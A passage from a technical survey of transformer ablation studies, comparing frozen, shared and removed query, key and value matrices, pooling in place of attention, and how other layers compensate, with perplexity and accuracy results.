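Freezing the feed-forward layers reduced recall the most, even per trainable parameter, which supports the view that they are the main place where associations are stored. But attention helps with storage too, because freezing the queries and keys lost nearly a third of the associations while removing only 8 per cent of the trainable parameters. Freezing may reduce capacity by more than these results show, because the standard model recalled every association and might have been able to store more.

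A comparison of depths gives the conditioning account some support. Zhong and Andreas had earlier trained transformers in which only the embeddings and output matrix could change. When Dong and colleagues repeated this with ten-digit addition, accuracy was 100 per cent with two layers but 24 per cent with eight, and the tokens' vectors grew more alike with depth. Their own model, which used fixed random mixing designed to keep signals stable, stayed at 100 per cent with up to 16 layers. The comparison is confounded because the second model's feed-forward layers were also trained. Despite its stability, that model did poorly at language modelling, with a perplexity on FineWeb-Edu 2.8 times the standard model's.

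### One vector as query and key

Kayyam, Gopal and Lewis (2026), in *Do Transformers Need Three Projections?*, kept all the matrices trainable but forced some of them to be equal. They trained language models with about 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens:

| Shared matrices | Perplexity on new text | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5.11 | – |
| keys and values | 5.27 | 3.1% |
| queries and keys | 5.36 | 4.9% |
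| all three | 6.41 | 25.4% |

Sharing queries and keys makes the scores symmetric, as in classical kernel smoothing, and did more harm than the other way of sharing a single pair. Kayyam and colleagues attribute the harm to symmetry, which they say removes the sense of direction that language needs, but they also point out that the causal mask already provides a direction.

A better explanation is that tokens become too fond of themselves. If $k_i$ is both the query and the key of token $i$, its score with itself is $|k_i|^2$, and its score with token $j$ is

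$$k_i\cdot k_j \le |k_i|\,|k_j|.$$

This can't be larger than both $|k_i|^2$ and $|k_j|^2$, so two tokens can never both attend more to each other than to themselves. The effect appears in one of the synthetic tasks, reversing a list, where each position must attend to its mirror image. That relation is symmetric, so symmetry is no obstacle, yet accuracy fell from 0.529 to 0.475. The attention maps formed an X, with tokens correctly attending to their mirror images on one diagonal and to themselves on the other.

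The shared matrix also rules out heads that look for a mismatch, like the discordance heads in Claude, because $W_KW_K^{\top}$ has no negative eigenvalues.

These results are evidence against the classical kernel, but not against the more general Nadaraya–Watson formula. Sharing queries and keys also does only limited harm, as Tsai and colleagues found earlier, and it did none in the image tests of Kayyam and colleagues. On CIFAR-100, for example, accuracy was 44.7 per cent with sharing and 43.0 per cent without.

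The drop in performance from sharing all three matrices was about three times the sum of the drops from the two partial restrictions. This is probably because each token then mostly retrieves vectors that resemble its own, which add little new information. The result is a problem for the version of the geometric account that derives attention from compression, since its layer also shares all three matrices. On Tiny-ImageNet, however, the single-matrix model was the most accurate, at 38.1 per cent against 33.1 for the standard model. Each model in that test had only one short training run, so the size of the lead is uncertain, but gathering similar vectors may suit images better than text.

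### One vector as key and value

Kayyam and colleagues found that sharing keys and values raised perplexity by only 3.1 per cent, even though a dictionary entry that returns its own key is useless. In larger models, with about 1.2 billion parameters, the increase was 2.5 per cent (from 5.004 to 5.128). They did not test shared queries and keys at that size.

The small cost doesn't mean that addresses and contents are the same thing. A key of 64 numbers could hold an address $a$ in its first half and content $c$ in its second. If the query is $(q, 0)$, then

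$$(q,\,0)\cdot(a,\,c) = q\cdot a,$$

and the content has no effect on the score. When the head returns the whole vector, the output matrix can ignore $a$ and pass on $c$. The dictionary survives inside a single vector, as long as the vector has room for both halves. The geometric account predicts that there should be room, because heads seem to use far fewer directions than they have.

Separate keys and values do seem to have some benefit beyond the extra parameters they add. Another design in the same study kept keys and values separate but had all the query heads use a single set of them. At the larger size, this design had fewer parameters than the model with shared keys and values (1.04 billion versus 1.12 billion), yet its perplexity was lower, at 5.057.

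Models trained with separate keys and values also use them differently. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) replaced the keys of distant tokens in already trained models with keys that encoded only the token's identity. This hardly changed the loss, though the model could no longer retrieve specific facts from far back. Doing the same to the values raised the loss considerably. So a model can learn to use one vector as both key and value, but a model that has learned to use two can't simply swap them.

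Designers have since used shared keys and values in much larger models, mainly to save memory by storing one vector per token instead of two. Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes* describes a Google model with 31 billion parameters that shares them in the 10 layers that attend to the whole text, but not in the 50 that attend only to the last 1,024 tokens. *Gemma 4* (2026), an overview of the same family, adds that keys in the sharing layers are twice the usual size, which would give each vector more room to hold both an address and content.

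DeepSeek-V4 shares keys and values too, according to the developers of vLLM, a program for running language models. Rotary position embedding causes a difficulty here, because it rotates the keys by their absolute positions and so rotates the values as well. DeepSeek's solution is to rotate the output back. If the querying token is at position $m$ and an earlier one at position $n$, undoing a rotation by $m$ leaves the earlier token's contribution as

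$$k_nR_nR_m^{-1} = k_nR_{n-m},$$

which depends only on the distance between them. These models prove that shared keys and values work at scale, though not that separate ones would have been no better.

### Attention without value matrices

When queries and keys are frozen, the model can still learn what information attention moves between tokens, but it can't directly learn which tokens to take it from. In *Simplifying Transformer Blocks* (2023), Bobby He and Thomas Hofmann did the reverse. They trained the queries and keys but fixed the value and output matrices to the identity in nearly every layer, so that each head copies a slice of other tokens' vectors unchanged. This removes half of the parameters in attention.

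The change worked only together with two others. They removed the skip connection around attention, and they replaced the attention matrix $A$ with

$$\alpha I + \beta A - \gamma C,$$

where $C$ is what $A$ would be if all the scores were zero. Training starts with $\alpha = \beta = \gamma = 1$ and zero queries. $A$ and $C$ then cancel, and every token attends only to itself.

An 18-layer model without the skip connection, trained on computer code, reached a loss of 1.178 with its value and output matrices fixed and 1.194 with them trainable. The trainable matrices drifted back towards the identity in almost every layer. With the skip connection restored, however, the model did better with trainable matrices. The value and output matrices are therefore dispensable only in the design without the skip connection, and we can't determine what they do from either result alone.

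He and Hofmann offer only what they call half-explanations. One is that these matrices are linear, with no activation function between them, so they may add little capacity. The models saw each piece of code only once and had a minimal generalisation gap, so the difference in loss comes from training rather than generalisation. On the GLUE tests, a simplified BERT with 101 million parameters scored 78.4, against 78.9 for a BERT with 120 million, a difference within the variation between runs. The largest models they tested had about 300 million parameters.

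### Pooling instead of attention

In vision models, attention itself can be replaced. *MetaFormer Is Actually What You Need for Vision* (Yu, Luo and colleagues, 2021) replaced it with pooling, which averages the vectors in a 3 by 3 square of neighbouring patches and subtracts the central one. Pooling has no parameters, and its weights don't depend on what the patches contain. A pooling model with 56 million parameters reached 82.1 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 81.8 per cent for DeiT-B, a well-tuned vision transformer with 86 million parameters.

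They concluded that the general design matters more than attention. Changing one part at a time in a small model gave:

| Change to the pooling model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 77.2% |
| fixed random mixing instead of pooling | 75.8% |
| no mixing at all | 74.3% |
| attention in the last two of four stages | 81.0% |
| no normalisation | 46.1% |
| no feed-forward layers | 5.7% |
| no skip connections | 0.1% |

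The score for no mixing is less surprising than it looks, because the patches still exchange information. Between stages, the network merges neighbouring patches into fewer, larger ones, as convolutional networks do. DeiT-B has no such stages, so it differs from these models in more than its use of attention. PVT is a fairer comparison because it uses attention and merges patches in a similar way. Its 44-million-parameter version scored 81.2 per cent, while a pooling model with 31 million parameters scored 81.4.

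The collapse without skip connections or normalisation fits the conditioning account. But it may make these parts look more important than they are, because Yu and colleagues removed each one without adjusting the starting weights to compensate. Ji and colleagues used that adjustment to get vision transformers to work without skip connections.

In the same table, adding attention to the last two stages raised accuracy by 3.8 points and brought the model to 16.5 million parameters. A deeper pooling model with 21 million parameters scored 80.3. Attention therefore gives more accuracy per parameter, even on images. Later designs in this line brought attention back. *DualFormer* (2026) describes one of them, CAFormer, which uses convolution in its early stages to pick up local detail and attention in its later stages to relate distant parts of the image.

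Pooling is kernel smoothing with equal weights inside a fixed window. Its success suggests that nearby image patches are usually relevant to each other, whatever they contain. In text, however, a pronoun may refer to a name hundreds of tokens back, and a window of fixed weights cannot single it out.

### How the other parts compensate

A model trained with one part changed can adapt all the others, and sometimes mathematics shows how. Karbevski and Mijoski (2025), in *W_K, W_V is Probably All You Need*, start from the fact that attention uses the token vectors only through $XW_Q$, $XW_K$ and $XW_V$. Suppose the earlier layers supplied $X' = XW_Q$ instead of $X$. The queries would then need no matrix at all, and the keys would be

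$$XW_K = X'\,W_Q^{-1}W_K,$$

which is $X'$ times a new key matrix. The same substitution works for the values. If $W_Q$ is invertible, nothing is lost.

The difficulty is making every earlier layer supply the transformed vectors. Karbevski and Mijoski proved that this is possible in networks without normalisation if the only skip connections are around attention, or if all layers share their weights. Ordinary transformers meet neither condition, so the researchers also ran an experiment. After they adjusted the scaling of the attention scores, a model with 117 million parameters and no query matrices matched a standard one with 124 million. Standard models shrunk to the size of the smaller model did measurably worse.

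This helps explain why freezing the queries does so little harm, since a random square matrix is almost always invertible and the other weights can absorb it. The proof does not cover freezing the keys as well. The result also makes the finding about shared queries and keys more precise. Deleting the query matrix and tying it to the key matrix remove the same number of parameters, but only tying forces each token's query to equal its key. A difference between queries and keys seems to be useful, however the model produces it.

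Compensation may work less well in bigger or better-trained models. The language models of Dong and colleagues had at most 12 layers and read 256 tokens at a time. The larger models of Kayyam and colleagues were trained on only about eight tokens per parameter, fewer than half as many as Chinchilla, and scored close to chance on standard tests. On HellaSwag, where guessing among the four options would score 25 per cent, the standard model scored 26.2 per cent and the one with shared keys and values scored 26.1. These scores are too close to chance to show whether sharing harms reasoning.

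Training settings can also favor one design over another. Dong and colleagues searched for the best settings for each task, which gives unusual designs a fair chance. Kayyam and colleagues used the same settings throughout, so some of the drop in performance from sharing may come from settings that suit the standard model. He and Hofmann suspect that the default settings they inherited also favor the standard model.

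Even a reliable result may fit several explanations. The failure of fixed mixing at retrieval fits the smoothing, multiplicative and lookup accounts equally well, because fixing the weights removes similarity, a product of features and addressing together. A finer experiment would keep weights that depend on the input but remove the product of query and key. The score could be a sum of two learned functions, $a(x_i) + b(x_j)$. Softmax cancels the first term, so every query would give the same relative weights to the tokens it can see, based on how important each looks by itself. If this model came close to the log perplexity of 3.16 reached with frozen queries and keys, picking out important tokens would explain most of attention's advantage over fixed mixing. If it stayed near 4.08, the advantage would come from matching one token to another.
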